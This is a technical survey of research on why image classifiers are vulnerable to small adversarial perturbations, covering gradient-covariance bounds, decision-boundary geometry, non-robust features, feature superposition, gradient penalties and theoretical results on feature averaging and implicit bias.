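In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) proved a limit on a network's robustness that depends on the eigenvalues of the gradient covariance. Their classifier has two classes and a single score f, which is positive for one class. The attacker tries to make f negative by adding a perturbation from a fixed subspace V, and may choose a different perturbation for each image.

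Their first theorem concerns alignment, the length of the gradient's projection onto V as a fraction of the gradient's full length. Let V be the span of the top k eigenvectors and s the share of the gradient covariance that their eigenvalues hold. Then for any α below $\sqrt s$, the proportion of images with an alignment of at least α is at least

$$\frac{s-\alpha^2}{1-\alpha^2}$$

The squared alignment has mean s over the images and is at most 1 for each. If a proportion q of images have an alignment of at least α, the mean is at most $q+(1-q)\alpha^2$, and solving for q gives the bound. When s = 0.9, at least 87% of images have an alignment of 0.5 or more. When s = 0.5, the guarantee falls to 33%, so the bound guarantees this alignment for most images only if the subspace holds well over half of the spectrum.

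Alignment gives the attacker a slope to follow within V, but the distance to the boundary matters too. Dohmatob and colleagues use its linear estimate, $m(x)=f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, as the margin. Their main theorem assumes that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let δ be the proportion of images with an alignment below α, and γ the proportion whose gradient is shorter than some β. For perturbations of length ε up to αβ/L,

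$$\text{fooling rate}\ \ge\ \Pr\!\big(m(x)\le\tfrac{\alpha\varepsilon}{2}\big)-\delta-\gamma$$

For example, suppose that s = 0.9, α = 0.5, no gradients are too short, and 95% of images have a margin of at most 1. Perturbations of length 4 within V then fool the classifier on at least about 82% of the images (95 − 13.3).

To prove this, they move the image from x along the part of the gradient that lies in V, in the direction that lowers f. If p is the length of that part, the score after a distance t is at most $f-pt+\tfrac12Lt^2$. The middle term is the change in score for a linear classifier, and the last is the most that curvature can offset. If f is no larger than p²/(2L), the expression reaches zero by t = 2f/p, which is at most 2m/α. The bound for a linear classifier would be m/α, so allowing for curvature doubles it.

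A ReLU network doesn't satisfy the assumption, because its gradient jumps. For such networks, the paper proves a second version that assumes the gradient varies by no more than a small θ within some radius of the image. The published constant in that version is missing a factor of α. The proof gives a fooling rate based on $m\le(\alpha-\theta/\beta)\varepsilon$, but the printed formula falsely implies that alignment doesn't matter for a linear classifier. The paper proves that very wide networks with random weights in all but the last layer meet the condition, and relies on experiments for fully trained networks.

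Those experiments used two-layer networks on artificial data and LeNet on the digits 0 and 8. With gradients from 1,000 examples, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and the fooling rate along its eigenvector rose quickly with ε and stayed above the predicted bound. This confirms the theorem, but a shared direction is easiest to find when there are only two classes, because a linear classifier then has one gradient direction, while with 1,000 classes it can have up to 999 independent ones.

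The experiments also subtract the average gradient before computing the covariance. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is weaker. In the extreme case of a linear classifier, every image has the same gradient. This is the clearest possible example of sharing, but the measurement doesn't detect it because subtracting the average leaves a matrix of zeros.

They also prove a result for universal perturbations without using gradients. If a class occupies a bounded region and its images are spread uniformly through it, a perturbation in some single direction fools the classifier on nearly all of them, and its length is only about $1/\sqrt d$ that of a typical image. This result depends heavily on the assumption of uniform spread. In a ball with thousands of dimensions, almost all the volume is close to the surface, so almost every image starts out near the boundary. If real images were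 spread this way, random noise would fool classifiers easily, and it usually doesn't.

### How many directions lead to the boundary

A gradient covariance takes one vector from each image, but Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that many more directions matter around each image. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the class, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, with most of the growth in the first few directions. On an ordinarily trained network, even the fiftieth perturbations were hard to see.

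By the rank bound, a linear classifier with ten classes is sensitive to at most nine independent directions. The other directions exist because the boundary curves, so they can't be found from the gradient at the image. A pooled spectrum with a few large eigenvalues can therefore occur even when the boundary is close to every image in dozens of directions.

Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary in random directions within each subspace and found it close there too. They kept only boundary points with legal pixel values, which for the ordinary network could leave as few as 40% of the sampled directions. The boundary may be much farther away in some of the excluded directions, so the region of easy attacks could be less continuous than the averages suggest.

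Their curvature measurements, which they present as a correction to earlier estimates, complicate the 2017 account. The boundary bent both towards and away from the image at every point they examined, and for ordinary networks it bent away on average. Universal perturbations need only some shared directions along which the boundary bends towards the image, so both findings can be right. Adversarial training flattened the boundary and moved it further from the image, with a much stronger effect than the choice of architecture. They built a separate subspace for each image, so their study does not show how many of the 50 directions different images share.

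### The rank of a perturbation as a picture

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank. Their theoretical argument is the rank bound, which they extend to attacks such as PGD by noting that each gradient step is also a combination of the Jacobian's rows.

The bound applies separately to each image and each step. Later steps can therefore leave the first step's subspace, and the argument establishes no connection between the subspaces of different images. Under an ℓ∞ limit, PGD also replaces each gradient with the signs of its entries, and the resulting vector generally lies outside the subspace.

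Their experiments measured another kind of rank. They treated each colour channel as a matrix of pixel rows and columns, computed its singular values, and recorded how much an attack changed them. Across 1,000 images, about 70% of the relative changes on ImageNet and about 80% on CUB-200 (a collection of bird photographs) were close to zero. They then used only the top 20% of singular values to rebuild perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation. The median ℓ2 length rose from 2.27 to 2.44.

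Discarding singular values can only shorten a perturbation, so the increase presumably comes from lengthening the rebuilt perturbations until they worked again. If the network is roughly linear over that distance, a 7.5% increase means that the top 20% of singular values held about 87% of the squared length. For a square image of pure noise, they would hold about 54%, and the length would have risen to about 3.1. The perturbations therefore seem to have more row-and-column structure than noise.

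A perturbation's rank as a matrix has little to do with how many directions images share. If an attack changes one pixel, a different one for each image, every perturbation has rank 1, but in a 224 × 224 channel there are 50,176 such perturbations, all perpendicular to one another. An attack that adds the same pattern of random noise to every image uses a perturbation with the full rank of 224, yet all the images share a single direction. Better evidence of sharing comes from Liu and colleagues, whose black-box attacks find shorter perturbations when they search a subspace learned from another network's gradients.

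## Experiments that change the training data or the network

Gradients and margins show where a trained network is sensitive, but not whether the training images, the architecture or the training method caused that sensitivity. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one of them, retraining the network and repeating the measurements.

### Margins along a known direction

With photographs, nobody knows in advance which patterns separate the classes. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) therefore begins with artificial data. The dataset has 10,000 examples of 100 numbers each. One direction, u₁, separates the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. A random rotation then mixes the directions, so u₁ does not align with any single input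 value.

They trained a network with ten hidden layers, which classified every test example correctly. Then they measured its margins on 1,000 examples with a version of DeepFool that searches only within a chosen subspace.

| Where the example may move | 5th percentile | Median margin | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along u₁ | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| Anywhere perpendicular to u₁ | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 |
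| A random 3-dimensional subspace | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 |
| A random 3-dimensional subspace perpendicular to u₁ | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 |

The boundary is about five times as far away in the noise directions as along u₁. A typical example lies √99, or about 9.9, from the centre of the noise, so a move of 12.36 usually ends outside the region that contains the training data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues add that even a linear classifier fitted to these examples would have finite margins in the noise directions.

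The two random subspaces are controls. The first overlaps slightly with u₁, which brings the boundary almost four times closer than in the second.

They conclude that networks create boundaries only along directions that help to separate the classes. A network doesn't necessarily use every such direction, though. In a second artificial data set, either of two directions could separate the classes. Along u₁, the classes lay a small distance ε on either side of zero. Along u₂, they alternated, with neighbouring groups 10 apart, so a boundary made of parallel sheets could give every example a margin of 5. When ε was below 0.2, the network used u₂ and made almost no use of u₁. Once ε passed 0.5, it switched abruptly to u₁ alone, where the margin was only about a tenth as large.

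Both solutions classified all test examples correctly, so training produced a fragile boundary even though a much more robust one was available. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training favours boundaries that let a straight path connect any two examples of the same class.

### Moving information between frequencies

Experiments on real images measured margins along spatial frequencies, using the discrete cosine transform. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had short margins at low frequencies and long ones at high frequencies. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had nearly even margins across the spectrum.

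The architecture could have caused this pattern, since convolutional layers might favour low frequencies whatever the data. To check, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the results. The short margins moved to the high frequencies on MNIST and ImageNet, although the new pattern didn't exactly mirror the old one. The swap could show little on CIFAR-10, because the margins there were already nearly even across frequencies.

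For CIFAR-10 they instead removed information, keeping only the lowest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 frequencies in each training image. A network trained on these filtered images had long margins at the removed frequencies. A network already trained on normal images showed the same effect after a few more epochs on filtered ones. Boundaries along a direction therefore seem to last only while the training images contain information along that direction that helps the network classify them.

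The network trained from scratch on filtered images scored 89.67% on normal test images, about three percentage points below the usual figure. But a network trained on normal images scored only 27.45% on filtered ones. It had come to depend on high frequencies, even though a network trained without them is almost as accurate. Jetley and colleagues found that deleting directions from a trained network's input lowers its accuracy. The filtering result suggests that retraining can recover much of that loss.

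These experiments are good evidence that the data determine where the short margins lie. They are weaker evidence about which property of the data matters, because swapping or removing frequencies changes both how much the images vary in each direction and how much information each direction carries about the class. In the second artificial data set, the examples varied far more along u₂ than along u₁, yet the network ignored u₂ once u₁ was easy enough to use, so large variation alone doesn't produce a short margin.

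### Training on relabelled images

If boundaries follow information in the training images, the tiny perturbations that push images across them might carry information too. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) by training networks on the perturbations.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robustly useful if $\mathbb{E}[\min_\delta y f(x+\delta)]$ is also positive, where δ is the worst permitted perturbation an attacker can pick for each image. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust, which means it helps to classify normal images but an attacker can make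 it indicate the wrong class.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" began by choosing a wrong class for each training image. The image was perturbed slightly until an ordinary network gave it that class, and its true label was then replaced with the wrong one. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". A new network was trained on these relabeled images and tested on unaltered images with their true labels.

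| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the third row, every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "deer". A network that learned only from the visible animals would then call test dogs "cat" and get almost everything wrong. The trained network was right 43.7% of the time, over four times the rate of guessing, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also applies to normal images.

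Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training set. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as to the training image. Ordinary training on the new pictures produced a network with substantial robustness on the normal test set. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness, so the procedure itself doesn't create robustness. Networks of other architectures gave the same results, so the pictures didn't merely encode the first network's weights.

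### Useful features or artefacts?

Three replies published that August questioned what the networks had learned from. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that an attack towards "frog" might add a faint trace of ordinary frog colouring, which a network could learn from when the labels are otherwise random. He trained a linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images was 23.5% after training on the random-class set and 6.81%, below guessing, after training on the fixed-class set. Leakage could explain part of the 63.3% accuracy from the random-class set. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which is the result for the ImageNet subset.) He found no sign that it contributed to the 43.7% from the fixed-class set, so that result is the better evidence for non-robust features.

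Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network and no others. His attack lowers the target network's loss for the wrong class t while also lowering the average loss of ten other networks for the true class y:

$$L(f,x,t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

He then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving every label to the next class in the list. The table gives his CIFAR-10 results for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The last column shows accuracy measured against the class after the true one, which a network would predict if it had learned from the visible content.

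| Attack | Fools its target | Fools a new network | Trained network, true labels | Trained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

His perturbations fool the network they target as reliably as PGD does, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about the true classes. Adversarial examples can therefore exploit quirks of a single network. However, the second term in his attack pushes ten other networks towards classifying each image as its true class, which could add non-robust features of that class. Those features would then help the new network learn the shifted labels. The perturbations may therefore contain useful features, but of the true class rather than the target class.

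Nakkiran's second example avoids this difficulty. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Because the pixel values are near −1 or +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped the network's prediction for almost every test image. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network, so the fragility came from memorising errors and not from any delicate pattern in the data.

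Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found that a network trained on unaltered images can generalise to normal test images even when every training label is wrong. He regards the relabelling result as a special case of learning from errors. The wrong labels in that experiment are another network's answers, so the new network may partly be copying it. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because Nakkiran's labels were also a network's answers, and the network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes.

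Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing a network's flaws won't remove the problem. They also said that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer. In their own tests, architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often by perturbations made for the original network. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, because they don't fool other networks and networks trained on the perturbed images learn nothing useful from them.

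Both kinds of adversarial example therefore exist, but it is still unclear how common each is. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts that the non-robust features predict labels in new images. It also describes experiments in which people guessed the computer's label well above chance for most of the adversarial images they saw, so these patterns may be partly visible to people.

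### Learned features that interfere

The way a network stores what it has learned can also make it sensitive to small input changes. A layer with m units can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more than m learned features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) study how an attacker can exploit this overlap.

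Suppose feature i has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1. Reading feature j off the layer gives

$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

Interference is the sum of the contributions that other active features make to a feature's reading because their directions overlap with its own. If two unit-length directions are 60° apart, their dot product is 0.5, so raising one feature by 1 raises the reading of the other by 0.5. Most features are inactive in normal images, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate combinations of features that normal images never contain.

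The first tests used a small linear network whose inputs were amounts of evidence for k classes. The true class was the one with the most evidence, so Stevinson and colleagues could recompute it after every perturbation and be certain that the attack had not changed it. The network passed the evidence through a layer of m units. When m equalled k, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any size tested. When they fixed m and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily. When they forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class. In this setting, superposition is enough to create adversarial examples.

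They also report that PGD perturbations closely match the direction predicted from interference, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence for interference than it seems, because for a linear network the predicted direction is the difference between two rows of the Jacobian, which is the best attack direction whether or not the classes overlap.

The image experiments used vision transformers with a narrow layer inserted just before the class scores. For each successful attack from class s to class t, Stevinson and colleagues compared two lists. One recorded how far the perturbation pushed each class's logit, according to the input gradients. The other was a prediction, $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$ for each class c, computed from the final layer's weights without looking at any image. They left out s and t themselves, because the attack's goal already determines which way those two logits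 move. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Width of the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the lists | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Average overlap between classes | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |

Interference predicts the side effects of an attack very well at width 2 but poorly at width 10. The correlation describes which classes an attack disturbs, not how often it succeeds, so the table doesn't show that the narrow network is easier to fool. The width-2 network is also much less accurate. In a repeat with ResNet-50, accuracy was higher and steadier, and overlap still rose as the layer narrowed.

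Part of the high correlation at width 2 is unavoidable. A successful attack must raise t's logit relative to s's, so it has to move the layer's two numbers in a direction within 90° of the predicted one. If the ten class vectors were spread evenly around a circle, random movements within that range would give an average correlation of roughly 2/π, or 0.64. The measured 0.89 is well above this value, which is a fairer baseline than zero. Chance agreement would be much weaker in ten dimensions, which would account for some of the fall to 0.16.

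Increasing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, can also produce the effect. When Stevinson and colleagues did this in transformers without a narrow layer, the number of principal components needed to describe the network's representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

They say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and the CIFAR-10 results support this. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually have hundreds of units for ten classes, so their class directions don't have to overlap, yet strong attacks succeed almost every time. If interference causes this vulnerability, it must be between features in earlier layers, which these experiments did not examine.

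### Lowering the sensitivity directly

If steep slopes and short margins cause the vulnerability, reducing them should make a network more robust. Adversarial training does this indirectly, by moving the training images slightly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that moving even a few images reshapes the boundary. They took a trained CIFAR-10 network, replaced 100 of its training images with adversarial copies that kept their true labels, and continued training. The boundary moved much further from those 100 images in the directions of the original attacks. It changed far less around 1,000 unchanged images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%.

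Adversarial training also increases margins outside the directions of the attack. During full adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the perturbations were almost entirely low-frequency, but the margins grew most at high frequencies.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, show what adversarial training does to the Jacobian. If the network is linear within a distance ε of an image, the largest change an attacker can make to its logits is

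$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2=\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\|J\delta\|_2=\varepsilon\sigma_1$$

Training against that attacker is therefore the same as penalising the Jacobian's largest singular value, σ₁, at every training image. The theorem extends this to other norms and shows that PGD becomes power iteration as its step size goes to infinity.

The equivalence is exact only if every permitted perturbation stays on the same linear piece of the network, the step size is infinite, and the attacker maximises the distance between the two sets of logits instead of the usual classification loss. Standard adversarial training does not meet these conditions, so experiments are needed to show whether the result is relevant in practice.

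Roth and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a direct penalty on σ₁ and compared them with adversarially trained ones, tuning the penalty so that both had the same accuracy on unaltered images. The two were equally robust to a ten-step PGD attack, and both had much smaller singular values than an ordinary network. Both also stayed close to linear for perturbations up to the limit used in training, which helps explain why the theorem works beyond a single linear piece.

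A third group of networks was trained with a penalty on the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix. The product of these values is an upper bound on σ₁ everywhere in image space. The penalty had almost no effect on the singular values measured at real images, or on robustness. Robustness depends on sensitivity near real images, but the bound can be very loose there, and a network may be steep in places where no real image lies.

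Controlling σ₁ directly takes as much computation as adversarial training. Penalising the ordinary loss gradient takes less, but Roth and colleagues expected it to protect poorly against multi-step attacks. A single gradient is like one round of power iteration, which often isn't enough to find the top singular vector.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, got much better results than that. They trained the network on unaltered ImageNet images, with no attacked ones, and penalised the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which determines the first-order effect of a gradient-sign step. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a mid-sized Swin transformer.

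| Training | Unaltered images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty needs five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for adversarial training with three attack steps. Its disadvantage relative to adversarial training grows with the size of the perturbation, as expected, because the penalty controls the slope only at the image itself.

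Earlier attempts probably failed because of the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained two versions of a ResNet-50 in the same way, one with ReLUs and one with smooth activations. The smooth version became about as robust as an adversarially trained network. The ReLU version lost accuracy on unaltered images and gained hardly any robustness. A ReLU network's slope changes abruptly, so it can be gentle at an image but steep nearby.

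Together, the results from the two penalties are good evidence that steep slopes near real images help cause the vulnerability and aren't just a side effect of it. Neither experiment tests whether the number of steep directions matters.

### How much of image space a class fills

A comparison by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), seems to contradict the idea that a few directions dominate. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability passed 0.9. They then estimated the set's dimension from the participation ratio of the samples' covariance and, separately, from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours.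 The second method gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images an ordinary network assigns to one class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| The same for the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The ordinary network's set therefore extends in nearly all of the 3,072 dimensions. The paper contrasts the 3,060 with roughly 20 for photographs, but these figures come from different measures. The figure for photographs is 10 on the measure that gives 3,060 for the network.

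Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets that lay further from random starting images. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the high dimension causes adversarial examples, because a set that fills most of image space passes close to every picture. They also doubt that non-robust features are the full explanation, because robust networks compress the whole set rather than just ignoring particular features.

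This evidence is correlational because the networks also differed in architecture, training data and training method, and no experiment changed the dimension while holding these fixed. Some of the correlation may also come from the sampling method, which starts from random noise that varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions. An ordinary network is so easy to fool that a short move makes it confident, so the samples remain almost as varied as the noise. A robust network requires a longer move, which changes the samples more. The participation ratio may therefore partly measure how easily the network is fooled.

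The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because clean photographs are only a small part of what people would accept as, for example, a frog. Any image inside the confident set can change slightly in every direction and stay inside, so strictly speaking the set has all 3,072 dimensions for every network. The same is true of the set of pictures that people would call a frog, since people still recognize a frog when the picture has faint speckle.

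The high dimension is compatible with a small number of sensitive directions, and may even follow from it. By the rank bound, a linear classifier with ten classes responds to at most nine directions, so moving an image along any of the other 3,063 leaves every probability unchanged. Shifting noise images along those nine is enough to make the classifier confidently label them as frogs. Even if the shift removed all variation in those nine directions, the images would still vary freely in the rest, and their participation ratio would be about 3,063. Images in a class can therefore vary in nearly every direction, even though a short move along the few sensitive directions can bring almost any picture into the class.

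This reconciliation is an inference from the geometry of a linear classifier, and Salvatore and colleagues do not report it. Real networks are nonlinear, and their sensitive directions change from image to image. The inference also doesn't explain the most robust networks, because a robust linear classifier would be insensitive to as many directions as a fragile one. Their much lower figure of about 250 must have another cause, perhaps the longer moves needed to reach the set, which can push many pixels to pure black or white in the same pattern in every sample. Measuring the Jacobian's spectrum and the dimension of the confident set on the same networks would test the inference.

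## Mathematical results on why few directions dominate

The experiments of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the training data determine where a network's short margins lie. Several proofs explain how gradient descent turns data into a few sensitive directions, mostly for networks with one hidden layer and artificial data. The rank bound and the fooling-rate theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues do not explain this, because the rank bound depends only on the number of classes and the theorem assumes shared gradients.

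### Feature averaging

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study data that fall into $k$ clusters. The cluster centres $\mu_j$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are perpendicular to one another. Each example is a centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in each of the $d$ dimensions. Some clusters make up the positive class and the rest the negative class. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, half of which add to the score and half of which subtract from it. Gradient descent adjusts only these units, starting from very small random weights.

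They prove that the weights of every positive unit approach a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and those of every negative unit a multiple of the sum of the negative centres. Up to a constant factor, the trained network computes

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)$$

where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the two sets of clusters. The reason lies in the update rule. Each step adds to a positive unit the positive examples that activate it, with more weight on those that the network fits badly, so clusters that lag behind catch up. Nothing in the two-class labels rewards a unit for keeping the clusters apart.

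This network classifies almost every new example correctly, but perturbations of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$ change almost every answer. In an example with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, five in each class, each centre has length 55.4. At the first positive centre, the positive sum is 3,072 and the negative sum is 0. Subtracting a tenth of every positive centre and adding a tenth of every negative one lowers the positive sum to 1,536 and raises the negative sum to 1,536, so the classes tie. This perturbation has length $\sqrt{3072/10}$, or about 17.5. The altered example still contains 90% of its own centre and only 10% of each negative one, so it still clearly belongs to its original cluster.

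A more robust network exists for the same data. It has one unit per cluster, which stays off unless the example's component along that cluster's centre is more than half the centre's length. An example at a centre must then move a distance of 27.7 before the score reaches zero, however many clusters there are.

Averaging also concentrates the gradients, which all lie in the plane spanned by the two sums. If noise switches on the other class's unit for half of the examples, the gradient covariance has eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and an effective dimension of 1.6. The top eigenvector is the attack direction. In the network with one unit per cluster, the gradients point in ten perpendicular directions and the effective dimension is 10.

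With ten clusters, the difference between 17.5 and 27.7 is modest. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are much more fragile, failing under perturbations with an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, about 6% of the length of a mid-grey picture. Averaging alone would explain this only if $1/\sqrt k$ were about 0.06, which means roughly 250 perpendicular clusters. The theorem also requires the dimension to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$ and the number of examples at least as fast as $k^7$. If the constants were 1, ten clusters would need ten billion dimensions. These conditions are probably much stricter than necessary, since Li and colleagues observed averaging in a simulation with 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

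### Finer labels

Li and colleagues also prove that the same kind of training gives a robust network when the labels identify each example's cluster. Each unit then aligns with a single cluster centre. To get a two-class answer, they add the softmax probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones. In the worked example, a confident network of this kind changes its answer only after the input moves about 39.2, halfway to the nearest centre of the other class.

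Finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but adds to every unit the sum of the cluster centres in that unit's class, and this network is as fragile as the averaging network. Robustness therefore also depends on which solution gradient descent reaches.

They tested the prediction by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. On the task of choosing between the two groups, a ResNet-18 trained on the original ten labels withstood PGD better than one trained on the two merged labels. The same was true on MNIST, with digits merged into odd and even. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on ten labels and still have almost no robust accuracy at the standard perturbation limit. If averaging explains their fragility, it must happen among finer features within each class, which have no labels.

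### The bias towards large margins

Other proofs reach the same direction without following training step by step. They use the fact that gradient descent with an infinitely small step size, called gradient flow, favours some of the many weight settings that fit the data. Once a two-layer ReLU network classifies its training examples well enough, gradient flow on the logistic loss drives the direction of its weight vector θ towards a solution of the first-order conditions for

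$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every training example}$$

where $y_i$ is +1 or −1. The margin here is the score relative to the size of the weights, not the distance from an image to the boundary. A network can have a large margin in this sense and a short one in image space.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) used this bias to prove that networks are fragile at their training examples when those examples are almost perpendicular to one another. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to clusters and to new examples. It proves that every network satisfying the conditions classifies new examples accurately, yet a perturbation along $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, where $y_j$ is the class of cluster j, flips its answers with a length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.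 This is the direction from the worked example, and apart from its sign, it is the same for every image and every such network. The theorem therefore predicts both universal perturbations and their transfer between networks.

The proof compares the network with the linear classifier whose weights are $\frac1d\sum_j y_j\mu_j$. That classifier gives every centre a score of +1 or −1, and its gradient has length $\sqrt{k/d}$, so moving a centre by $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to flip the prediction. Under the first-order conditions, each unit's weights are a weighted sum of training examples, and Frei and colleagues show that all the clusters contribute similar amounts. The network therefore remains sensitive to all k centres at once, even though it is nonlinear. Its width doesn't matter, so this mechanism differs from superposition, which requires a shortage of units.

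The setting is again far from photographs. If the centres are perpendicular and d = 3,072, the published conditions allow at most nine clusters when the noise has standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, and none when it has standard deviation 1. The outcome may also depend on details of the setup. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a theorem that gradient flow learns robust classifiers for Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres. Those data closely resemble Li and colleagues', so the different outcome presumably comes from the network or the training.

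### Data confined to a subspace

The same paper cites a theorem that adversarial examples exist in two-layer ReLU networks when the data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. The basic mechanism takes only a line of algebra. For a unit with weights w, the gradient of the training loss is a weighted sum of the training examples,

$$\nabla_w L=\sum_i c_i x_i$$

If every training input $x_i$ lies in the same subspace, so does every update to $w$. The part of $w$ perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random initial value, unless weight decay shrinks it. The network can therefore respond to changes that never occur in the data, and training on unaltered examples does not remove this sensitivity.

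Under this mechanism, a network is sensitive in directions that depend on its random starting weights, so separately trained networks needn't share them. The mechanism doesn't explain why a few of those directions would dominate.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested nearly this situation by training a network on CIFAR-10 images filtered to keep only low frequencies, which confined the data to a quarter of the dimensions. The network had large margins at the removed frequencies, so leftover initial weights had little effect there. However, the algebra doesn't carry over directly to convolutional layers, because they apply the same weights to many overlapping patches.

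### The average gradient outer product

In an averaging network, the hidden weights span the same plane as the gradients. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that something similar happens in trained networks generally. For a network with one output, they compute the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

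$$A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

This is the unnormalised gradient covariance, so $z^\top Az$ is the average squared slope along a unit direction z.

If W holds the first layer's weights, $z^\top W^\top Wz$ is the squared size of that layer's response to z before its activation. The Neural Feature Ansatz is the conjecture that $W^\top W$ is proportional to A, or in later versions to a power of A. If it holds for the first layer, the patterns that layer amplifies most are also the ones that change the network's output most. For a deeper layer, A is computed from gradients with respect to that layer's input.

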